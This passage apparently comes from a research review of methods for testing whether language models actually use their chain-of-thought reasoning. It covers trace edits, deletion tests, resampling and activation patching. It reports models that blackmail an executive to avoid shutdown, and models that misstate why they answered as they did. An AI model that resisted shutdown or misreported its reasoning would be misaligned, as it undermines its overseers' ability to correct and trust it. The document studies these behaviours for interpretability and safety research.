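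Following an edit can be misleading too. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 the product 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which it had already calculated correctly as 159,973,388,714,262. They changed one digit of that result, so that it read 159,973,389,714,262, and returned the working to the model as its "previous thought". In one example, the new working reached the last addition with the right numbers,

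159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082

and then gave the altered total instead of the correct one. The altered number clearly influenced this answer. But the model had the steps for a correct calculation in front of it, so its response doesn't show that it would normally copy a total without calculating. Cui and colleagues used only a few problems and supplied the working in the prompt, where a model may treat it differently from reasoning it is in the middle of writing.

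Even so, an answer of 14 is better evidence than an answer of 8. On CRUXEval, the edited value is the only obvious source of a 14. Llama-3.1-70B followed many such edits, which shows that it can read its result from the trace and often does. A model could answer 8 because it ignored the trace, because it checked the trace, or because the trace was too unusual for it to use. Replacing values inside the model instead of in its text is one way to investigate which of these happened.

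### What happens if only correct answers count

Researchers often restrict a test to questions that the model originally answered correctly, as Hou and colleagues did in their check of image crops. Pan and Pan (2026) show in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* that this restriction can change the result, though it seems sensible because it is hard to tell what a wrong answer was based on.

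For each item, let A be 1 if the model gives the right new answer after the edit and 0 otherwise. Let K be 1 if its original answer was right and 0 otherwise. Then

rate among correct items − rate among all items = Cov(A, K) / P(K = 1)

where Cov(A, K), the covariance, is positive if the two tend to occur together and negative if one tends to occur without the other. The formula follows from the definitions and needs no assumptions about how the model works.

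Pan and Pan tested Zhipu AI's model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic tasks in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. They then replaced one intermediate step with a given value and asked the model again.

| | Right new answer after the edit | Wrong or no answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

Over all tasks, the model gave the right new answer in 507 of 1,000 cases, or 50.7%. Among the 515 tasks it had originally solved, it did so in 299, or 58.1%. The formula gives the same difference of 7.4 points:

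(0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 ≈ 0.074

Three other models also scored higher on the correct items, by 1.6 to 6.0 points, but for two of them the difference could be due to chance.

This is partly because the filter keeps easier tasks. When a task had one step that could be edited, GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals and 92% of the edited versions. When a task had seven such steps, it solved 42% of the originals and 32% of the edited versions. Variation in the number of these steps accounts for about 43% of the 7.4 points, and the rest has no established explanation.

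These edits change the question rather than the model's trace, so the 50.7% doesn't measure how much GLM-5.3 depends on what it writes. It is close to the model's accuracy on the original tasks (51.5%), and many of the failures may be ordinary arithmetic mistakes. The formula still applies to edited traces.

With code, the distortion could go the other way. Suppose a model computes 50 of 100 outputs directly from the function, gets 40 of them right and never follows an edit to its trace. It takes the other 50 from its trace, gets 20 right and always follows the edit. It then follows 50% of all edits, but only 33% (20 of 60) of those on items it answered correctly. A researcher who kept only the correct items would underestimate how much the model uses its traces. By the same reasoning, the CRUXEval results for corruptions alone can't be generalized to all traces, because only correct traces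 were corrupted.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every item whenever the right new answer is known. With known-target edits it always is, so there is no reason to filter items.

### Harmless edits as a control

Any edit to a trace may disturb the model. Researchers can measure this effect with a *placebo edit*, which changes the text but not the answer that follows from it. In the example with `f(3)`, they could change x from 3 to 5 on the last line of the trace and leave y = 4. The trace would then contain a false value, as it does after the real edit, but the implied answer would still be 8 because the return line uses only y. If the model often gave a different answer, the disturbance alone would explain part of its response to the real edit.

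Pan and Pan include a placebo condition in their design, with edits that preserve the meaning of the task, but they don't report placebo scores for individual models. One model, qwen3.8-max, solved all 20 of its original tasks but only 12 of the edited ones. Its placebo score could show whether the new values caused the failures or whether any change to the text would have.

In medicine, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) pairs destructive edits, such as replacing a decisive word in the reasoning, with harmless ones, such as inserting a neutral sentence. It records whether the reasoning after the edit changes and whether the diagnosis changes. This helps distinguish a model that takes the edit into account but keeps its diagnosis from one that ignores the edit.

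A model can pass a placebo test by ignoring edits. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about which points in a network are connected. The researchers edited one premise in each of 345 questions, once so that the answer stayed the same and once so that it reversed. Between an early and a late stage of training, accuracy rose from 79% to 97% when the edit preserved the answer and fell from 63% to 21% when it reversed the answer. If the researchers had used only edits that preserved the answer, the model would have seemed to be getting better at handling changes, although it may only have been learning to ignore them.

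## What follows when a step is removed and the answer stays the same

A known-target edit needs a rule for working out the new answer, such as a function to run or a checklist to count. Most prose traces have no such rule. If someone deletes a sentence about a blood test from a medical trace, no calculation gives the diagnosis that should follow. For these traces, researchers delete, corrupt or insert text and record only whether the answer changes.

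Much of the evidence that models write reasoning they don't use consists of answers that stay the same after the reasoning is edited. These answers are harder to interpret than ones that change, because a changed answer at least shows that the edit had some effect, even if it only disturbed the model.

### Cutting a trace short

Many of these tests date to 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried several in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had it write 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut each trace off before the first sentence and then after each sentence in turn, and asked for the answer each time. In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest of the trace.

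In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. In the altered trace, the 24% became 20%, and the model correctly calculated 6% from that. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was closer. If it had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the model had used the wrong figure.

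The table shows results for four of the eight sets. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever the researchers intervened, and higher scores mean it changed more often.

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
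| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on ARC Easy and two other datasets. On ARC Easy, the model almost always answered correctly without the trace. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have introduced almost as many errors as it corrected. On most tasks, larger models relied on their traces less than smaller ones did.

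Lanham and colleagues treated an answer that stays the same when the reasoning is truncated as a sign of *post-hoc* reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already certain. Each of their tests was meant to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, and they did not regard any single test as conclusive.

### The sentence that states the answer

Traces often end by stating the answer, as the one about TVs did. A model that copies the answer from the last sentence will do worse when researchers cut that sentence off, and in the test, the drop will count as reliance on the reasoning.

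In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave open models finished solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution by swapping operations and raising numbers by one, which lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the answer line but left the reasoning in place, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

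Garcia also left all the reasoning correct and changed only the stated answer. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave it in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%. The largest model may have followed the steps or solved the problem from the question alone. Garcia therefore recommends also asking each question without providing a solution. If a model does equally well that way, its resistance to corrupted steps doesn't show whether it uses the steps.

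The solutions came from the dataset, so these results show how models read a finished solution. A model may use its own steps differently while writing them.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied a deletion test to 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. The test needs only ordinary access to a model, so it also works on commercial ones. The questions covered review sentiment, school mathematics, news topics, medicine, common sense and science. Basu and Chakraborty split each trace into sentences, deleted one at a time, and asked the model to answer again from the question and the remaining sentences. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer. They also gave the model the question with only one sentence of the trace. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that produced the original answer on their own.

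On 486 medical questions, deleting one sentence of Claude Opus 4.6-R's reasoning changed its answer only 1.7% of the time, and a single sentence on its own was enough to produce the original answer 88.9% of the time. For GPT-5.4 on sentiment analysis, deleting a sentence changed the answer 0.1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative" and conclude that most of the models they tested produce it.

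OpenAI's o4-mini appeared to be the main exception, with a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6% on sentiment. Basu and Chakraborty credit its training by reinforcement learning, but the low sufficiency suggests that the software often failed to find an answer in the model's reply. The model could still see the review and had only two labels to choose from, so even random guesses would have matched the original answer about half the time. Before it was corrected, a faulty rule for reading answers had put Claude's necessity on news topics at 73% instead of 3.5%.

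The low figures for Claude are more believable, but they don't show that its reasoning was decorative. In a medical trace that Basu and Chakraborty use as an illustration, the last step gives both the diagnosis and the letter of the answer. A model given such a trace with an earlier sentence removed can still copy the letter from the last step. The high sufficiency is also weak evidence, because the model could have answered from the question alone.

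Deleting single sentences from a trace may reveal little about whether the model relies on it, as Basu and Chakraborty's results for Kimi-K2.5 on school mathematics show. The model solved 96% of the problems with a trace and 2% without one, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty infer that the structure of the trace helps and its content doesn't. A simpler explanation is that the remaining sentences usually contained enough to finish the calculation.

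### Two routes to the same answer

Take again the count of integers up to 200 that are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5, and suppose a model writes two steps:

A. There are 66 multiples of 3, 40 of 5 and 13 of both, so the count is 66 + 40 − 2 × 13 = 80.

The answer is B. Every block of 15 integers contains 6 that qualify, so the 13 blocks up to 195 contain 78. With 198 and 200, that makes 80.

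Either step alone is enough to reach the answer. The table compares two imaginary models. One takes its answer from whatever steps it receives and guesses 75 if it receives none. The other always works out its answer from the question.

| Steps the model receives | Model that uses the steps | Model that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 80 |
| A only | 80 | 80 |
| B only | 80 | 80 |
| None | 75 | 80 |

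Deleting one step changes nothing for either model, so both have a necessity of 0% and a sufficiency of 100%. Basu and Chakraborty combine the two measures into a score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Both models score 0, although the answer of one comes entirely from its trace. Only removing both steps tells them apart.

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most a fraction 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1%, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for judging a short review. But the inequality gives the opposite limit:

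necessity ≤ 1/k, so k ≤ 1/necessity = 1,000

It allows at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero.

Even when a trace has only one route to the answer, the answer can stay the same after a deletion if the model recovers the missing information. If step A were two sentences and the first gave the number of multiples of 15 as 13, deleting that sentence would still leave the 13 in the formula. Even without the formula, a capable model can divide 200 by 15 in its activations. But it may still have taken the 13 from the trace when the sentence was there.

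Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a test in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* that takes backup routes into account. They make small changes to the numbers in a step and ask for an answer immediately after it, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Let p(c, s) be the probability of the model's original answer, where c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and s is 1 or 0 in the same way for the step itself. Then

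score = ½ |p(1, 1) − p(1, 0)| + ½ |p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)|

For step B, the first difference is 0 if the model can always use A instead. The second difference is measured with A altered to give 83. It is 0.6 if the model answers 80 in 60% of runs when B is intact and in none when B is also altered. Step B then scores 0.3, the average of the two differences, whereas the deletion test would score it 0.

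Many steps still scored close to zero. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's scored 0.005 or less. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of a model's steps, its accuracy didn't drop much, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

However, the score probably underrates early steps. A model made to answer a tenth of the way through a long solution will probably be wrong whether or not the latest step is sound, so both differences are close to zero even if the rest of the solution builds on that step. Later steps scored higher on average. The pruning result is better evidence that many steps are unnecessary, although a pruned trace may still state the answer near its end.

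### How models recover from damaged traces

In the tests by Garcia, Zhao and colleagues, and Basu and Chakraborty, the model must answer without further reasoning. A reasoning model that can keep writing can also preserve its answer by repairing the damage. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) studied this by interrupting nine open models at five points in their own correct traces, making one of seven changes, and letting each model continue eight times. The changes included a correct step by another model, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step and an invented mathematical fact.

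In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9 into the model's reasoning, the model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation. When they inserted a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, it noted that its problem was about a two-digit number.

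Most of the models almost always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations were correct. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. QwQ-32B's traces were 167% longer than the originals after the Wikipedia text, not counting the insertion, and 16% longer after a wrong step. An edit can therefore change much of what a model writes without changing its final answer.

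Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover from changes to their reasoning. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but the share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the opening of an unrelated train of thought was inserted a tenth of the way into the reasoning on logic problems, adding "Wait" after it raised the recovery rate by about 20 points on average.

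Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, halving the share of doubtful sentences. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it preserved the meaning. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that paraphrasing made little difference, but their model's traces were only a few sentences long. In a long trace, the style of the opening may influence whether a model goes on to check its work. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers paraphrased everything up to the interruption, while each of the other changes altered only one step.

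A model may recover by solving the problem again from the question, so the results do not show that the damaged steps had been useful. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued damaged traces written by the smallest model. The smallest model recovered in 67% of cases with QwQ-32B's traces and 65% with its own. Success depended far more on which model continued the trace than on what the trace already contained. The test used only problems that every model had solved before. Selecting problems this way can raise the success rate, as Pan and Pan showed for edited arithmetic tasks, and recovery may be less common on harder problems.

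### Inserted reasons that models follow and don't report

Models are much more likely to follow inserted text when nothing in the question contradicts it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 50 requests whose answers almost always include a particular item. For example, a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century almost always includes Einstein. They then began the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave that item out. One version gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The other gave an extreme reason, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

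| Model | Item included, no insertion | Item included, plausible reason | Item included, extreme reason | Admits plausible reason | Admits extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The last two columns come from asking the models afterward why they had not mentioned the item. The models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields, instead of the inserted one. Qwen3-235B was an exception when the inserted reason was plausible. A model's explanation of its answer is therefore poor evidence about its trace, even when researchers know exactly which sentence changed the answer.

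Hao and colleagues conclude that traces causally shape answers. Their experiment shows that text in a trace *can* determine an answer, but it may provide little evidence about ordinary steps, because the inserted sentence is effectively an instruction. The type of question also matters, because a model can check a false rule about multiplication against the problem, but there is no correct list of great scientists for it to return to.

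### When an edit changes how the trace is used

A model that detects an edit may stop relying on text it would otherwise have used. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Schrödinger's CoT* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model added three-digit numbers in stages. For 111 + 435, its trace gives 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed the second stage to begin "611 + 30" and checked whether the model continued with 641 or 541.

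The model followed such edits 39.3% of the time on average across five stages of the trace, and 21.1% of the time at the second stage. The 611 contradicts the 511 just before it, so the low second-stage rate may not mean that the model rarely uses the number written there.

To test whether the contradiction lowered the figure, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns in unedited runs on other sums. These patterns determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. When the researchers forced the model to use them while processing the edited traces, it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns from edited runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so the forcing alone does not explain the increase. The model's attention had apparently shifted away from the altered number. Kang and colleagues conclude that an experiment on a trace can change the mechanism it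 is supposed to measure.

Forcing the attention patterns may keep a model from making checks it would normally make, so 73.3% isn't necessarily how much the model relies on the number in ordinary use. The finding also concerns one stage of a simple task.

Kang and colleagues also let the model finish its trace after an edit and classified 60 of the results by hand. In 73% the model explicitly corrected the error, and in 13% it gave the right sum even though its written steps led to a different answer. In 10% it used the error in a new calculation. For 252 + 175, for example, it continued from a mistaken 500 by writing 252 + 500 − 325. The researchers interpreted this as the model justifying an answer it already had. But 500 − 325 is 175, one of the numbers in the question, so the model could have written the step without knowing the sum.

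### Comparing many continuations

In resampling, researchers stop a model just before a step, let it continue many times, and compare the outcomes with those of continuations that include the original step. This avoids artificial edits, because all the text comes from the model.

However, the model may restate the removed content later. Macar and colleagues addressed this in studying models that blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. They resampled each sentence 100 times and first required only that the replacement differ in meaning from the original. By this measure, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. They then kept resampling until the content was also absent from the rest of the trace. Under this stricter test, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and their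 absence hardly affected the outcome. Macar and colleagues infer that self-preservation does not meaningfully drive the blackmail. However, their evidence covers only written statements, and a model might act on that motive without writing it down.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) use resampling in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* to measure every step in a mathematical trace. Let V(s) be the probability that the model ends with its original answer if it continues from the text s. The importance of the next step, a, is

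advantage = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

They estimated each probability V from 50 continuations. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and V did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, V rose from about 52% to 94%.

Steps like the one about point A were rare. For Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 points. But as Du and colleagues acknowledge, a step can have no advantage and still be essential. If the model would state in every continuation that there are 13 multiples of 15, the chance of reaching 80 is the same just before that sentence as just after it. Advantage identifies the points where a trace could have gone differently, and reveals little about steps the model was bound to take.

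The same limit affects one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of traces in which a correct answer was likely from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each continuation includes all the reasoning the model has yet to write, so a high probability at the start shows that the model reliably solves the problem by writing. It may not have had the answer when it started.

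Du and colleagues then tested whether the important steps can be recognised from the text. Language models acting as judges did somewhat better than chance. Models trained for the task did well on traces that led to wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% were in fact important, close to the maximum that measurement noise allowed. On traces that led to correct answers, the figure was only 8–16%, when about 72% was possible. Part of the difference may be that the decisive step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. In a correct solution, it may be a remark like the one about point A, which reads much like the earlier remark that changed nothing.

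## Replacing the internal values behind a written step

Most of the tests described so far change the text that a model reads. The model can detect the change and repair it, or it can rely less on the altered text, as Kang and colleagues found with three-digit sums. *Activation patching* leaves the text unchanged and replaces internal values in one run with values recorded in another. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares this to debugging. A programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same line, copies the value of one variable from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the first run then produces the output expected of the second, that variable controls the output.

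A language model has no named variables, but researchers can copy the activations at the tokens of a written step. Suppose a prompt lists four facts about invented names:

- The guide of Blicket is Forp.
- The rival of Forp is Grunkum.
- The owner of Grunkum is Tazzle.
- The owner of Vorple is Sneb.

The question asks for the owner of the rival of the guide of Blicket. The model writes Forp as step 1, Grunkum as step 2 and Tazzle as step 3, and answers Tazzle. To test step 2, a researcher does the following:

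1. Change the second fact to "The rival of Forp is Vorple" and run the model again, so that it writes Vorple as step 2.
2. Record the activations at the tokens of "Vorple" in one layer.
3. Return to the original prompt and insert the recorded activations at the tokens of "Grunkum" in step 2.
4. Let the model continue from there.

The prompt still gives Grunkum as the rival, and step 2 still reads "Grunkum". If the model now answers Sneb, it took its answer from the activations at step 2. This is a known-target edit to the model's activations instead of its text.

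### Patching and editing the same steps

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on 250 chains of two to six lookups, 50 of each length. The names were invented, so the models could not recall answers from training. They also edited the text of the same steps by replacing the written name, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only chains that a model had originally answered correctly and in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B.

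The table shows how often Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer.

| Change | Switched to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| New name in the text of the step | 88.2% |
| New activations at the step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
| New activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| New activations at a random place outside the step | 11.3% |
| New activations after the model has answered | 0% |

The last three rows are controls. Inserting the activations at a random place rarely had the predicted effect, so the position matters. In another control, the activations came from a name that appeared nowhere in the prompt's facts. The model answered with that name in only 1–15% of cases, so it is unlikely that the model just repeats any inserted name.

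Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the fact in the prompt to estimate the highest score the method could reach. Patching a written step worked about 93% as often as patching the fact, based on the figures in the table (the paper gives 96%). They conclude that the model's answer depends on most of the written steps, but that text editing overstates how many. In a step-by-step comparison, 111 steps passed only the text edit and 14 passed only the patch, a difference of 11.4 percentage points in pass rate.

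### Why the two tests disagree

The difference could also mean that patching misses some steps the model uses. With invented names, the model can get the answer only from the facts in the prompt, yet patching the relevant fact changed the answer as predicted just 83% of the time. Text editing scored higher than 83%, which was supposed to be the upper limit.

A patch replaces a step less completely than an edit, which changes the name in every layer. When the researchers insert new activations at layer 8, the layers below still process "Grunkum", and later tokens can still retrieve the name from those layers through attention. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, part of one is also lost. Patching had no effect from about layer 20 onward, probably because the model had already read the step in earlier layers. In the earliest layers, patching is almost the same as changing the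 word, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane based their main result on layer 8 rather than layer 4, where the score was 78.3%.

They also object that after a text edit, the model may simply be rereading its altered transcript. But a model uses a written trace by rereading it, since each forward pass starts from the tokens, so the edit more directly tests whether the answer depends on the words. However, the altered word stays visible and contradicts the prompt, which can make a model less likely to follow the edit. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since Qwen3-4B followed edits more often than patches.

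Text edits worked more often than patching, by 20.2 percentage points in two-step chains and 6.6 points in six-step chains. Patching worked 75–79% of the time at every length, so the gap narrowed because text edits worked less often in longer chains. One reason may be that the tests included the last step of each chain, which already names the answer, so the model only has to copy it. Last steps are half the steps in a two-step chain and a sixth of those in the longest chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane apparently did include last steps, since they made 873 text edits and the 250 chains have only 750 earlier steps.

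Qwen3-1.7B followed 54.8% of patches and 67.6% of edits. Its score under patching fell from 68% for two-step chains to 30% for six-step chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this drop as reasoning that turns into narration as problems get harder. However, its score under text editing was only 9 to 19 points higher at each length, so it must have fallen by at least 28 points too. Both tests require the model to complete the rest of the chain correctly from the new name. After a change to the first of six steps, five lookups remain, and a mistake in any of them counts as a failure even if the model used the altered step. Qwen3-1.7B produced usable answers to fewer than half of the original chains, so such mistakes were probably common.

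The task also makes dependence likely, because each step feeds the next, the prompt tells the model to write every step, and only one route leads to the answer. Ordinary mathematical reasoning often has other routes to the answer, which a patch to one step would leave intact. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only two small models from one family and caution that mathematics and code may differ from this task.

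### Sub-answers computed along the way

Patching can also help locate where in a trace a model works out its answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied this with small systems of equations. One question is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ? After three worked examples, the model copies both equations and works out B = 5. It then copies the first equation again, substitutes 5 for B to get A = 1 + 5, and ends with A = 6.

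They began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a value, such as that of B, from the activations at one position and layer. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. On problems like this one, the best probe for A in Qwen2.5-7B was right 17.9% of the time before the trace began and at least 97% of the time during it. The best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time before the trace and 100% during it. Accuracy first exceeded 90% for B around the point where the model writes B = 5, and for A around the point where it writes A = 6. Eight other models showed the same order.

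When a problem contained an equation that wasn't needed for the answer, no probe recovered its variable's value more than 44% of the time. The models seem to have computed mainly the values they needed, though the 50.5% for B suggests that they start some of the work on simple sums while processing the question.

Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from problems with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the question barely affected Qwen2.5-7B's final answer. Patching the trace could change the final answer to the other problem's, but mainly near its end. The 5 in A = 1 + 5 depended on the earlier B = 5, which in turn depended on the B = 2 + 3 just before it in the trace. Kudo and colleagues call this a recency bias and conclude that, in their setting, the traces faithfully reflect the model's computation.

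The format contributes to this result because the trace repeats the equations from the question. When the model writes B = 5, it can find 2 + 3 a few tokens back. The researchers also kept the rest of the trace fixed and let the model generate only the token under test, so the experiment doesn't measure how the question influences which steps the model writes.

A probe that succeeds just before a value appears may be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated this upcoming word from the final answer on reasoning tasks with several candidate answers. They took traces in which Qwen3.5-4B mentions a wrong candidate before it first names its final answer, and probed the token just before the wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right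 only 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance.

Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, where the final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next candidate. A successful probe therefore doesn't always show whether the model has decided. In Kudo and colleagues' problems, the value the model has just calculated is also the next one it writes, so the probes can't distinguish the two. The patching results are better evidence that the model uses the values.

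A probe's result also depends on where in the reasoning researchers place it. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed for a model's decision at four points in its reasoning. Up to three quarters of the way through, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was about as good as a predictor given only text. At the end, the score was 0.976. By then the model has written its explanation, so the probe may be picking up information that the model copied from its own text.

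### When later steps stop mattering

If a model settles its answer partway through a trace, the remaining steps may add little. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that this happens about 70–85% of the way through. Despite the title, the main test edits text and does not patch activations. The researchers corrupted one step, deleted all later steps, and measured the model's margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer's first token exceeds that of the best alternative. The effect of the corruption is

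100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

A value of 100 means the margin has disappeared. The average on school mathematics was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For Gemma-2-9B on logic problems, it was −52.5, so corrupting the reasoning widened the margin in favor of the correct answer.

The researchers use the term "reasoning horizon" for the step with the largest average effect, excluding the first step. The table gives its position for each model and task.

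| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine positions are between 70% and 85%. For two models on the logic problems, the last step had the largest effect, so there were no later steps that could have mattered less. The paper also acknowledges that a small effect is ambiguous, because the steps before the corrupted one may already have been enough to reach the answer.

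Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the position varies even more between models. They cut traces off after each sentence, had the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence, leaving out questions the model could answer correctly without a trace. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across four sets of questions, Gemma-4-26B reached this point after 13–23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Both models therefore wrote a large part of their reasoning after their answer had stabilised.

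To test the later part directly, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the jump, and in 61% when they came before it and the trace ended at the jump. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model could rely on an intact first part only when the altered numbers came after the jump.

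The model often rechecks its answer in the later sentences, and a check that finds no mistake might have corrected the answer if it had been wrong. The jump in confidence also doesn't necessarily mark the moment when the model worked out the answer. If the jump comes at the sentence that states the result, confidence would rise there because the model can now copy the result.

### Information that is present but unused

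A probe can extract a value from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that value. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that chooses between two answers. It always gives the first answer a score of 0, and gives the second −1 when the second is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model picks the answer with the higher score, so it always chooses the first, but anyone who looks at the second score can tell which answer is correct.

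Real models show a similar pattern. In one test, a prompt assigned tasks to several names, added distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. When gpt-oss-20b gave the wrong task, a probe could still read the correct one from its activations 73% of the time. In a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the task a probe had read. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The result shows that the model's later layers respond to the information when someone strengthens it, but not that the model normally uses it in that form.

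The carry in addition is a useful test because its correct value is always known. In 247 + 131 = 378, a carry of 1 into the tens column would change the answer to 388 and leave the other digits the same. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could read the carries in Olmo-3-7B while it worked through sums in writing. Dalton then patched the activations at the eight tokens before the relevant column, using 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries. The model never gave the answer that the changed carry would produce. A more flexible method, which learns which part of the activations to swap, succeeded in 12.5% of cases for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier version.

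The model may still use carries despite these failures. It may spread the information over many positions or layers, or use it somewhere Dalton didn't patch. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that patching results depend on which runs researchers compare, how much they replace, and how they measure the effect. A patch that produces the predicted answer is therefore stronger evidence than one that changes nothing, and the same is true of edits to text.

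Patching can also exaggerate what a model does with its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the activations at single tokens of a trace and inserted them into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. On average over 25 tasks, the model then answered correctly for 17% of these patches with Llama 3.1 8B and 28% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

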